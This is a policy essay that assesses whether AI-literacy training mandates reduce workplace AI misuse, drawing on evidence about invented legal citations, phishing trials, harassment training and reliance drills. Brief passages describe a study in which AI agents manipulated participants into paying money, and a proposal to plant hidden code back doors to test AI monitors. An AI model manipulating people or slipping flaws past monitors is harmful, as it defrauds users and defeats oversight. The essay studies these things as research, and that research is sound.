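*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 32,000 workers, for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, 58% of employees deliberately used AI at work, and almost half admitted to using it inappropriately.

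Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI. (These figures must refer to people who use AI at work, since only 58% of employees do.) In addition, 57% said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work.

The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, just before Article 4 began to apply. It could serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of the EU's literacy duty, but Melbourne and KPMG don't appear to have repeated it.

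In Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, only 39% of people reported any AI training, and 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Even if trained workers misused AI less than untrained ones, that wouldn't show that training was the reason. Careful people may be more likely to sign up for training. Employers that pay for courses probably also pay for an approved chatbot, which gives staff less reason to use a free one.

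The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because people who never use AI can't misuse it. Suppose a company has 1,000 trained and 1,000 untrained employees. Of the trained employees, 800 use AI and 400 of those sometimes misuse it. Of the untrained employees, 400 use AI and 240 of those sometimes misuse it. Trained employees are then more likely than untrained ones to misuse AI (40% against 24%), but among employees who use AI, the trained ones are less likely to misuse it (50% against 60%). Neither comparison measures the course's effect, since the company may have sent its keenest AI users on it.

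Self-reported misuse can also change after a course even if behaviour doesn't. People may report more misuse because the course taught them to recognise it, or less because they learned which answer sounds right.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Misuse by lawyers is easier to observe, because court filings are often public and anyone can look up a cited case. Lawyers have also had plenty of warning. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers in 2023 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A year later, the American Bar Association explained what the duty of competence means for generative AI.

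Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

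Most of the growth came after the bar's guidance, but this doesn't show that guidance and courses failed, because the count can rise even as lawyers become more careful. If 2% of 1,000 AI-assisted briefs contain an invented case one year, and 1% of 4,000 do the next, the number of bad briefs doubles from 20 to 40 even though the rate has halved.

AI use has been growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers also now know to look for fakes, and Charlotin has built an automated checker that finds them, so courts probably catch a larger share than they did in 2023.

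Many of the people in the database also never trained as lawyers. Among its 50 newest entries in early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. The lawyers' share may be even lower in Britain. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms, but warns that these aren't error rates and that some entries are only suspected cases.

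The number of people representing themselves is growing as well. *Pro Se Automation* found that their share of new US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, rose from a steady 11% or so to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports that one in five complaints now contains AI-generated text. That figure is uncertain because AI-text detectors are unreliable. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a test in which paraphrasing cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. A compulsory course for lawyers would not reach these litigants.

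### Has the number of cases started to fall?

In April 2026, Charlotin thought the rate was still increasing, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). But the figures Robert now gives fall from 462 decisions in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

Some of that fall may disappear as more decisions are found. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. Charlotin knew of only 712 at the end of 2025, so about 230 older decisions have been found since, an increase of a third. A similar increase would raise the third quarter from 376 to about 500. The earlier quarters may also grow, but probably by less. The database also dates each entry by the court's decision, which can come many months after the filing, so a course that changed lawyers' habits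 this autumn would hardly show yet.

If the fall is real, it may be due to better AI models and tools, which Robert reports is Charlotin's main explanation. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever invented references. But progress hasn't been steady. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its legal citations, significantly more than the GPT-4o models before it. That model is about a year old, so the result is weak evidence against Charlotin's explanation for the latest quarters.

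Anyone who blames courses for the rise would have to credit them with the fall, and the count supports neither conclusion.

### Training as a punishment

Some courts treat training as a remedy. Four of the 50 cases from Charlotin's database led to compulsory legal education. In a case involving a prosecutor, Georgia's Supreme Court ordered 12 hours of legal education and a six-month suspension from appearing before that court. A federal court in California ordered four hours of live classes and a $1,001 fine for a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool made for legal work.

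Nobody appears to have studied whether lawyers sent on a course reoffend less often than lawyers who are only fined. The comparison would need care, because public embarrassment probably changes most lawyers' habits by itself. Fines can also be far larger than the cost of a course. OPB reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. A penalty that large gives lawyers a stronger reason to check AI output than a course alone does.

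In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a brief filed in January 2026 contained invented quotations and legal propositions, even though the lawyer at fault had already completed AI training. The judge, Will (2026), noted that the supposed correction only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases in place. She ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain themselves, including what the firm did about training.

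Brinsa reports that the case ended in November, when the court fined the lawyer $2,500 and decided that ordering another course would be redundant. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had taken several courses on AI ethics and had led training for colleagues. More than 200 employees had completed the firm's course before the brief was filed. The lawyer had left the citations to a junior colleague and a paralegal and never checked them personally.

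This case shows that knowing about invented citations isn't enough to make someone open the cited cases, even someone who knows the subject well enough to teach it. But one case can't show that the firm's training failed, because the training may have led other employees to file hundreds of careful briefs.

### The phishing trial

A phishing email tricks its reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Employers have spent years training people to recognise such emails, and researchers have tested this training on a larger scale than anyone has attempted for AI literacy training.

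In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten rounds of simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. They randomly assigned the employees to groups. Those who clicked a bad link were shown one of several kinds of training page, except in the control group, which received no training. Across the ten rounds, the trained groups' failure rate averaged only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

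The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about updating their Outlook password, but about 31% fell for one about a change to the holiday policy. In three-quarters of cases, people spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fall for a later email, though they may have been more conscientious to start with.

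The hospital system also required an annual cybersecurity course. How recently employees had taken it was not significantly related to whether they failed. This part of the study wasn't randomised, but it is probably the closest parallel to the yearly AI course in Texas.

How much of this carries over to AI depends on the kind of misuse. Phishing emails are designed to fool people, but a clerk who knows the rule "never paste customers' letters into this chatbot" can follow it without having to detect a trick. Training may therefore work better against leaks of confidential data than against phishing, at least when people leak data because they don't know the rule.

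If I were an employer, I would expect the opposite with unchecked AI output. Unlike clicking on a phishing link, not checking what an AI wrote saves people time, so they have a reason every day to skip the checks they were trained to do.

A small effect from training could still be more valuable for AI misuse than for phishing. An attacker may need only one employee's password to get into a network, so cutting the failure rate slightly leaves the organisation almost as exposed as before. Many harms from AI misuse affect different people separately. If a cheap course prevented 1.7 of every 100 careless letters, the customers who would have received them would benefit, even if the other letters still went out.

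### Can training protect people from persuasion by AI?

An employer's course will not stop a fraudster from using a chatbot, but it might help the fraudster's targets. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers and learn to pick the responses that earn a reward. The tutorial also shows how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

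The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to this tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then interacted with one of three AI agents built with ChatGPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means without giving a specific cause, and one helped book a hotel while promoting "featured" hotels.

The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial, which means the share of people persuaded fell by less than 42%. In the video group, 32.4% of those who met the money-seeking agent agreed to pay. If the average effect applied there, the figure would fall to about 22%, which would still be a useful result for such a short lesson. But the average effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 1% to a 66% reduction in the odds.

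The experiment has other weaknesses as a guide to fraud:

- The participants knew that no real money would change hands.
- They met the agent soon after the lesson, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts a week.
- The tutorial differed from the video in both content and format. Playing a game may have made people more alert whatever it taught.

The tutorial also made people less likely to go along with the charity and hotel agents, although the researchers considered both ethical. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may build a general resistance that doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. The Estonian pupils who rejected ChatGPT's correct answers showed the same problem.

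The tutorial group showed some signs of better judgement. Among participants who paid, they gave more to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63) and less to the money-seeking agent ($43 against $61). These subgroups are small and include only people who had already given in, so the differences may mean little. The tutorial group also rated the hotel agent as more truthful, which doesn't clearly show better judgement because the agent was steering them towards particular hotels.

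People rated their own AI literacy higher after the tutorial, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted persuasion, so the questionnaire didn't measure whatever helped people resist.

### Why employers rarely find out

Most employers record too few incidents to tell whether a course reduced misuse. If rare incidents happen independently, the yearly count typically varies by about the square root of its average. A company that averages 10 recorded incidents a year should therefore expect the count to vary by about 3 by chance.

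Suppose the company runs a course and the count drops from 10 to 7. A 30% fall would be an excellent result for a course, but with an average of 10, the company would record 7 or fewer in about 22% of years even if the course did nothing. The count for the year before the course also varies, which makes comparing the two years even less certain.

| Incidents expected without training | Effect of a 30% reduction | Typical chance variation in the difference |
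|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 fewer | About 4 |
| 50 | 15 fewer | About 9 |
| 150 | 45 fewer | About 16 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction at the usual level of statistical significance, the company would need roughly 150 incidents without training to compare with about 105 after it. At 10 incidents a year before training, that means 15 years of records before the course and 15 after. Thirty companies of this size could collect the same data in one year if a random half of them trained their staff. In practice, the study would need more companies, because incident counts vary between companies for reasons other than chance.

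Incident records can mislead if a course changes how often people report misuse, and collecting more of them won't fix this. Suppose 100 incidents happen each year and staff report 10% of them, so the company records 10. A good course cuts the real number to 70 and also persuades more staff to admit misuse, which raises the reporting rate to 20%, so the company now records 14. Misuse has fallen by 30%, but recorded incidents have risen by 40%, and a manager might well cancel the course as a result.

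Studies of misuse should look for it directly instead of relying on reports, and should count the occasions on which it could have happened. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did this on a large scale. It checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of the errors.

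New Jersey's compulsory technology credit for lawyers starts in January 2027. To test whether it reduces citation errors, researchers could check every citation in a sample of lawyers' briefs filed in New Jersey and a few neighbouring states before and after that date. The comparison would be imperfect because lawyers can earn the credit without studying AI. Checking only whether the cited cases exist would also miss errors like those in *Leiske v. Kidd*, where the cases were real but didn't support the brief's claims.

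To test whether training protects confidential data, a large employer could train its teams in random order and use network logs to compare uploads to unapproved AI sites, per hundred employees, between teams that had and hadn't yet taken the course. The count would need to continue for months to show whether any improvement faded. But the logs wouldn't show what people did on their own phones. If the course mainly taught staff that the company was watching, they could switch to uploading from their phones, and the figures would improve without customers' data being any safer.

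## Do these requirements change practice or only produce paperwork?

A company can show full attendance at a course even if its staff responded by moving their uploads to their own phones. This is **compliance theatre**, activity that shows an organisation following a rule without advancing the rule's purpose. The EU's literacy duty leaves plenty of room for it. Most surveys since February 2025 show that many employers offer AI training and many don't, but none shows that the duty changed how people work. American employers have run harassment training for decades, and whether it helped or did harm seems to have depended on the design of the course.

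### Four questions

Every rule produces some paperwork, so a full filing cabinet isn't evidence of theatre. Four questions help to tell the difference:

1. Is the goal measurable? Two inspectors with the same evidence should agree on whether the organisation has reached it.
2. Does anyone check competence rather than attendance?
3. Does failure have a consequence? Failure here means staff who can't do the task, not only a missing form.
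4. Does the organisation change anything besides training, such as workloads, permissions or the software itself?

If the electricity company files forty certificates and does nothing else, the answer to all four questions is no. The answers would be yes if it compared fifty summaries a month with the original letters, aimed to catch every wrong meter reading, and, when clerks missed too many errors, required their manager to explain why and give them more time per letter. The company might produce less paperwork this way.

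The questions measure the risk that a course is only for show, but they can't prove that it is. A course may improve the clerks' work even though nobody checks, and a company can manipulate almost any measure. To prove that a course is only for show, someone would have to show that it did nothing to achieve its purpose, and hardly anyone has run trials that could do so.

### Why paper and practice come apart

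In their classic paper *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations have departments, policies and programmes because society expects them to. The usual theory had been that organisations have these because they help to coordinate the work. A recognised programme makes an organisation look responsible and helps it answer claims of negligence, whether or not the programme works.

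The programmes organisations are expected to run are general, while daily work is full of exceptions, so following them strictly can get in the way. Dropping them, however, would damage the organisation's reputation. Organisations commonly respond by **decoupling**, which means keeping the programme but loosening its connection to the work. Goals become vague, and managers stop collecting data on results and count categories instead, as in Meyer and Rowan's remark that "Schools produce students, not learning." Accrediting bodies and government agencies often accept credentials at face value because that is easier and more stable than inspecting the work.

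Organisations can become decoupled without anyone cheating. Meyer and Rowan thought people in such organisations mostly act in good faith, and that this good faith may be the best way to get real effort out of them. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse, so "theatre" is a harsher word than their theory supports.

Lauren Edelman, a legal scholar and sociologist at Berkeley, extended the idea to law. Her main case, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains, was the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. Employers decided for themselves what counted as compliance, and the courts gradually accepted their answer. *Let's Talk* (2019), an article applying Edelman's work to financial regulation, names three conditions that make this more likely: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of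 outcomes, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the law for their clients.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) tested part of this theory on a representative sample of federal discrimination rulings from the 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges treated the existence of a policy or complaints office as a sign of fairness without examining whether it was adequate. The link was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. This is a correlation, and some judges may have cited the policy only because they already thought the employer should win.

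### From a vague duty to an accepted record

The literacy duty meets all three of Edelman's conditions, and one can follow the process she described step by step:

1. Legislators adopt an open-ended duty. Employers must support AI literacy, but the law sets no level for anyone to reach.
2. Consultants and course sellers explain what the duty means in practice.
3. Employers adopt similar visible measures, usually a course and a list of who took it.
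4. An authority investigating a company asks for the list, because it can read a list in an afternoon and can't test four hundred employees.
5. The authority, or later a court, accepts the list as compliance, and other employers copy it.

The first three steps are under way. The last two are still predictions, because no enforcement action under Article 4 has become public.

Intermediaries have an interest in making the legal risk look large. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's book, Dobbin describes personnel managers and diversity experts who exaggerated employers' legal risk to sell them compliance measures. Similarly, a vendor's article for mid-sized companies, *Article 4 EU AI Act* (Vallon, 2026), announced "fines from August 2026", although EU law sets no specific fine for breaching Article 4 and national penalties vary.

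But not all intermediaries behave this way. MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4*, also from a vendor, describes the fines correctly. It also advises employers to record how they assessed people's understanding, which is more than the Commission asks for. MuchSkills sells skills software and has its own reasons to recommend assessments, but if customers follow the advice, they will apply a stricter version of the duty than the official one.

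Less encouragingly, the European Commission said within months that an internal record was enough, whereas American employers went through decades of litigation before courts routinely accepted their paperwork.

### What employers did after February 2025

The most detailed official figures come from Statistik Austria's *IKT-Einsatz in Unternehmen 2025* (2026), a survey of firms with at least ten employees. It ran from February to July 2025, the first months of the duty. Among firms that used AI, 83% let employees take AI training. That sounds like near-universal compliance until one looks at the kind of training:

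| Form of training | Share of firms offering any training | Share of all AI-using firms |
|---|---|---|
| Self-study or learning from colleagues | 94% | About 78% |
| In-house courses and similar formats | 56% | About 46% |
| Outside providers | 37% | About 31% |

More than half of AI-using firms therefore had no organised in-house training. Learning from a colleague has some value, and it may help our clerk more than a video about neural networks would. But a firm can say that it allows self-study even if none of its employees do any.

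Only 34% of the AI-using firms had guidelines on AI. This is the official figure closest to answering the fourth question, since guidelines can change what people do at work. About nine in ten sets of guidelines covered data protection or other legal matters, and a similar share covered IT security.

German figures are lower. *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) found that about half of the establishments using generative AI offered AI training or planned to. Those still planning it in 2025 were already late, because the duty had applied since February. The Austrian survey excluded the smallest firms and counted self-study, which may explain much of the gap between the two countries. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, IAW (2026) found that larger establishments were more likely than small ones to back up their use of generative AI with training,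 investment or formal rules.

Surveys of employees look worse still. According to a 2025 survey for Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, employers offered no AI training to 70% of employees. But many of those employees may not have used AI. The full version of Friedrich and Kagerl's brief, IAB (2026), cites an estimate that 31% of German employees used AI for work in 2025, about the same as the share who could have been offered training. These figures don't show how much the two groups overlapped, so employers may have offered training to nearly everyone who used AI for work or to almost none of them.

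IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that many companies in the European Commission's collection of literacy practices said well over 80% of their workforce had basic AI training. These companies volunteered to take part, and the Commission gathered the first batch of entries between December 2024 and February 2025 from firms that had signed its voluntary AI Pact, so those entries mostly describe training from before the literacy duty began.

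Commercial surveys need even more caution. Protiviti's *From Obligation to Opportunity* cites a DataCamp survey finding that 42% of enterprises provide basic AI or data training at scale. Both companies benefit if the training gap looks wide, because Protiviti sells help with literacy programmes and DataCamp sells courses.

There appear to be no official figures on how long this training lasts or what employers spend on it. The surveys also don't isolate the effect of the law. The share of Austrian firms using AI rose from 20% to 30% between 2024 and 2025, and training would presumably have spread with it anyway. The IAPP reports that many programmes predated the duty and that companies kept strengthening them while the Commission was considering whether to drop it. This suggests that these companies weren't training people just for show, but also that they would have trained them without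 Article 4.

### Compliance tools that leave the duty out

Some organisations may not even produce the paperwork. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 free tools, most of them online questionnaires, that tell people what the AI Act requires of them. Ten covered the Act's prohibitions and its definition of high-risk systems, but only six covered Article 4.

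The researchers also ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaire tools, which produced 48 reports. Only three of the tools mentioned literacy obligations in their reports. One case was a company using an email spam filter, which carries minimal risk under the Act. The literacy duty may be the only one that applies to such a company, so a tool that omits it could lead the user to think the company has no obligations.

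Tao and colleagues suggest that the tools omit Article 4 simply because their questions cover a particular AI system, while literacy concerns the whole organisation. The omission still matters because the most likely users are small firms without lawyers, and one of the tools had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The researchers warn of a "false sense of compliance". The European Commission's checker does cover Article 4.

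### What harassment training did

Harassment training is a useful comparison because American employers adopted it widely, partly for legal protection, and researchers have decades of data on it. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that having a complaints procedure could help an employer defend itself in harassment cases. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) reports that by 2002, 98% of the employers in its sample had such a procedure, 82% trained managers and 64% trained other employees.

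Earlier surveys had given little reason to expect harassment training to reduce harassment. Federal agencies had almost no such training in 1980, but three-quarters of federal workers had completed it by 1987. In both years, 42% of women said they had experienced at least one of six specified forms of harassment in the previous two years. The figure was 44% in 1994. Growing awareness of what counts as harassment could have increased reporting and hidden a decline, but this is less likely because the surveys named the behaviours.

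Dobbin and Kalev followed 805 employers from 1971 to 2002. They couldn't observe harassment directly, so they measured the share of women in management instead, reasoning that harassment drives women to quit. They compared this share before and after each workplace introduced a programme, accounting for other personnel policies and wider trends.

Training for managers taught them to recognise harassment and step in. After this training began, the number of white women in management rose by an estimated 16% in workplaces with very few women managers. The numbers of black, Hispanic and Asian-American women in management rose by 14–16% in workplaces where women already held more than 37.5% of management jobs. Training for ordinary employees mostly listed forbidden behaviour and penalties. After employers introduced this training, white women's share of management fell, mainly where women held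 the most management jobs.

Dobbin and Kalev favour the explanation that the first kind of course treated people as allies and the second treated them as suspects. In laboratory studies, some men who already scored high on a scale measuring likelihood to harass scored even higher after training on forbidden behaviour. The University of Georgia's *Reducing sexual harassment at work is complicated, researcher advises* describes experiments in which policy training provoked a backlash against women, especially among men committed to traditional gender norms.

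These results are not from a randomised trial, and a firm that starts training managers may also be improving in ways not recorded in the data. However, diversity training for managers did not show the same gains. This supports the study's interpretation, because it means the gains probably did not come only from a general signal that the employer cared about equality.

Krieger and colleagues also cite research on diversity programmes in which setting concrete goals and holding employers accountable for them increased the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training did little and may have harmed some groups. This fairly directly supports asking about measurable goals and consequences.

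How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. A course on checking summaries doesn't accuse anyone of harassment, so a similar backlash seems unlikely, though a course full of prohibitions could cause a milder one by teaching staff to hide their use of AI. The parallel with managers is more useful, because a team leader who learns to notice that a clerk is approving sixty summaries an hour can do something about it, while the clerk usually can't change the target.

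### What a soft duty can still do

Defenders can accept most of this and still want to keep Article 4. An employee who wanted the company to pay for AI training used to have to show that it would be profitable, but can now say that the law requires it. Digital Workplace Group's *Whose job is AI literacy?* tells managers that this may be one of the strongest arguments they will ever have for investing in their staff's digital skills. The group is a consultancy with an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound. Whoever has to keep the record also has a reason to ask which AI tools people use, and may be the first person in the company to do so.

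Small beginnings like these can grow. Meyer and Rowan observed that people who publicly commit to a programme often work informally to make it succeed. Dobbin, a sharp critic of symbolic measures, concedes that some do promote opportunity.

The record can also count against the company. Suppose its March course warned clerks that summaries sometimes leave out medical equipment, and the company changed nothing. If a clerk disconnects the customer on dialysis in November, the customer's lawyer can use the course slides to show that the company knew of the danger. An employer with no record will struggle to explain what it did to prevent the accident. So even paperwork can support a claim, as long as courts read it critically.

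The weak point is that they may not, as the American judges in Krieger and colleagues' study often didn't. Krawiec found in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that US law in many fields reduces the liability of organisations with "effective" internal compliance structures, though there is little evidence that these structures prevent misconduct.

Article 4 also helps workers, mainly as a bargaining position, because it places a duty on the employer without spelling out a right for the individual. A clerk whose manager introduces a chatbot without instruction can cite it, as can a temporary worker or freelancer who uses the chatbot on the company's behalf. It may matter most after a mistake, when an untrained clerk can argue that the employer is at fault.

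### Who gets the blame, and who gets the money?

A clerk who has been trained can no longer make that argument. With a certificate on file, the company can call the disconnection human error. Critics therefore say that literacy rules excuse unsafe products by shifting responsibility to users.

There is an economic argument for this criticism. Suppose 500 companies use the same summarising tool, with 40 clerks each. With a €9.90 course and 90 minutes of working time at €30 an hour, training costs about €55 per clerk, or €1.1 million for all 20,000. The seller could instead link every statement in a summary to the line it came from, for a one-time cost of €300,000. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The redesign would cost less overall, but the seller has little reason to pay for it because its customers bear the cost of training.

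Abolishing the literacy duty wouldn't give the seller a reason to include those links either. The clerk would have the same summaries and no training. Training might even help if it taught software buyers to ask for the links. The critics' political argument is stronger. Dobbin warns that symbolic measures can make the public complacent about a problem the measures fail to address, and a government that has passed a literacy rule may feel less pressure to regulate how ordinary AI tools present their output. There is no clear evidence yet that this has happened in the EU.

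The complaint about course sellers is weaker. Article 4 requires no certificate, many free courses are available, and only about 31% of AI-using firms in the Austrian survey used outside providers. Sellers' influence on what employers think the law requires is more concerning than their profits.

### Four verdicts

The four questions have different answers for the EU duty, the Texas mandate for public employees, a €9.90 certificate sold for Article 4 compliance, and Beijing's compulsory school lessons.

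| Instrument | Measurable goal? | Competence check? | Consequence? | Change besides training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU literacy duty | No level set | Not required | Varies by country; none public so far | Optional |
| Texas mandate | For attendance only | No exam required | Loss of grants, for missed training | Not required |
| €9.90 certificate | For completion only | No evidence of job performance | None for the employer | None |
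| Beijing's school lessons | For hours only | Not part of the hours rule | Unclear | Limits on young pupils' use of AI |

As it stands, the EU duty in Article 4 is a weak instrument for changing the behaviour of careless employers. It mostly produces paperwork in organisations that want nothing more. A conscientious employer can use it to do serious work, but that employer needed the duty least, and an authority that sees only records may be unable to tell the two kinds of employer apart.

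Texas is much better at making training happen, but its penalty applies only to attendance, and the phishing trial gives little reason to expect much from a yearly course. The mandate probably affects attendance more than how employees work, though testing them before and after the course could show otherwise.

An AI literacy certificate is only paperwork when a company buys it as proof of compliance, because the law doesn't require such proof and the certificate doesn't show that the holder has any practical skill. The same course can be useful to an employer that buys it as a cheap introduction and then checks people's work.

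The school lessons seem the least likely to produce only paperwork, because they take up teaching time and China's guidance also restricts what young pupils can do with AI. Their benefit is still unproven, because eight hours of lessons could be as useful as the French workshop or as unhelpful as the Estonian text.

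## What would a more effective requirement look like?

A requirement aimed at results would test whether people catch AI errors in their ordinary work, and would hold the employer responsible if they don't. Airports test screeners this way by inserting fake guns and bombs into X-ray images. Employers could use the same method for office work, but it takes more effort than a short course and can upset staff. It also doesn't help a reviewer who has no time to check the AI's work or no power to overrule it. People who oversee AI agents need different training, because they may never see the output that a course teaches people to check.

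### What a law could demand instead of attendance

The smallest change would be to require training tied to the job. A loan officer would study the bank's own scoring tool, including examples of applicants it scores inaccurately, instead of watching a general introduction to AI. This is fairly cheap and fits the limited evidence that people learn most from practice on real mistakes. But an inspector would still see only that the course took place, and someone would have to rewrite the material whenever the tool changed.

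A performance test would show whether the loan officer can spot a poorly founded score. Certifiers already know how to build an exam from an analysis of the job. However, an annual exam shows what people do when they know someone is watching, which may be quite different from what they do on a busy workday.

Licences go further, and some other dangerous jobs already require them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the American rules. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. The operator must also take an operating test every year. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

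Rules about recent practice make sense because skill can fade when automation does the work, and a one-off exam wouldn't detect a later decline. After doctors began using AI in colonoscopy, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before, though the study was observational and other changes may have contributed. Gan and Gan also simulated organisations that choose how much practice to pay for. The one with the best automated checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when it first failed. The one with the weakest checker caught 86.8% while it worked and 75.0% when it first failed.

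A licence to oversee AI in hiring or lending could require a minimum number of cases reviewed without AI, a regular test, and supervised work for anyone who falls short. It would be expensive and would shrink the pool of people who can do the job, and it might still not guarantee the skill that matters. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal in which neither the lawyer who filed invented cases nor the trial court that relied on them in its order had caught them. Legal qualifications evidently didn't ensure that anyone looked the cases up. Licences are easiest to justify for the few roles in which one missed error can kill someone or do irreversible damage.

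A law could also regulate the workplace or the product instead of the person. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. A seller that made corrections easy would help every user, including those who had skipped the course. But design rules that suit a credit-scoring tool may be useless for a chatbot. Sellers may also resist such rules, because users sometimes dislike features that make them think harder, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) acknowledges.

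A legislator can combine these. Job-specific training is probably enough for an advertising agency's chatbot, while a bank's scoring tool justifies regular testing and duties on the workplace as well.

### Planting errors on purpose

An employer can test people during ordinary work by planting errors among the AI's real output. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) calls this a reliance drill. It defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A fair drill therefore includes only errors that the person could have avoided without AI.

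The main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients. In about one email in a thousand, the AI inserts a small but important medical error. If the doctor tries to send that email, the system blocks it and points out the error. Doctors who keep missing errors might take a course. If many doctors keep missing them, the hospital should look for a fault in how it organises the work, and could even stop using the AI.

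Hunter and colleagues proposed a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, but reported no results. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, also gives no results. It notes that some researchers have suggested periodic tests of employees or reliance drills, lists AI literacy as another proposal, and describes the usefulness of such methods as "highly context-dependent". The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't endorse these proposals.

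Even the companies that build the most advanced AI don't appear to test their human reviewers this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many get past both their automated monitors and their staff. Apollo has run tests like this on AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published one for the human reviewers behind those monitors.

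An employer could instead track the real defects that turn up in AI output. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording how serious each defect was, whether a person had reviewed the output, and how long the defect went unnoticed. Tracking real defects deceives nobody, but the employer can count only those that someone eventually finds, so the worst reviewers could have the fewest recorded defects. With planted errors, the employer knows from the start how many there are.

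### What airports have learned

Real bombs are so rare that an airport screener may never see one, and people get worse at finding things that hardly ever appear. Threat image projection deals with this by inserting stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs into images of passengers' bags. The screener gets feedback, and the airport records the share of inserted threats each screener finds.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and can resume work only after passing an image test. American screeners must also complete 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours of training on the job and pass a certification test before they start, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the GAO, the US Congress's watchdog.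 They must then pass a review every year to stay employed.

This is far stricter than any AI literacy rule, but the evidence that inserting false threats makes screeners better is mostly indirect. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect frequent feedback to help, but they studied how realistic the images were. Screeners at the European airport that supplied the images found 88% of the false threats, but they may not find real ones at the same rate.

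One reason is that some of the images look fake. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600, and their ratings implied that 34% of the airport's false threats had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays but only 8% for images of bags. Screeners could learn to look for badly inserted pictures instead of weapons. Similarly, if an employer always planted the same clumsy kind of error in AI summaries, employees could learn to look for that kind of error instead of real ones.

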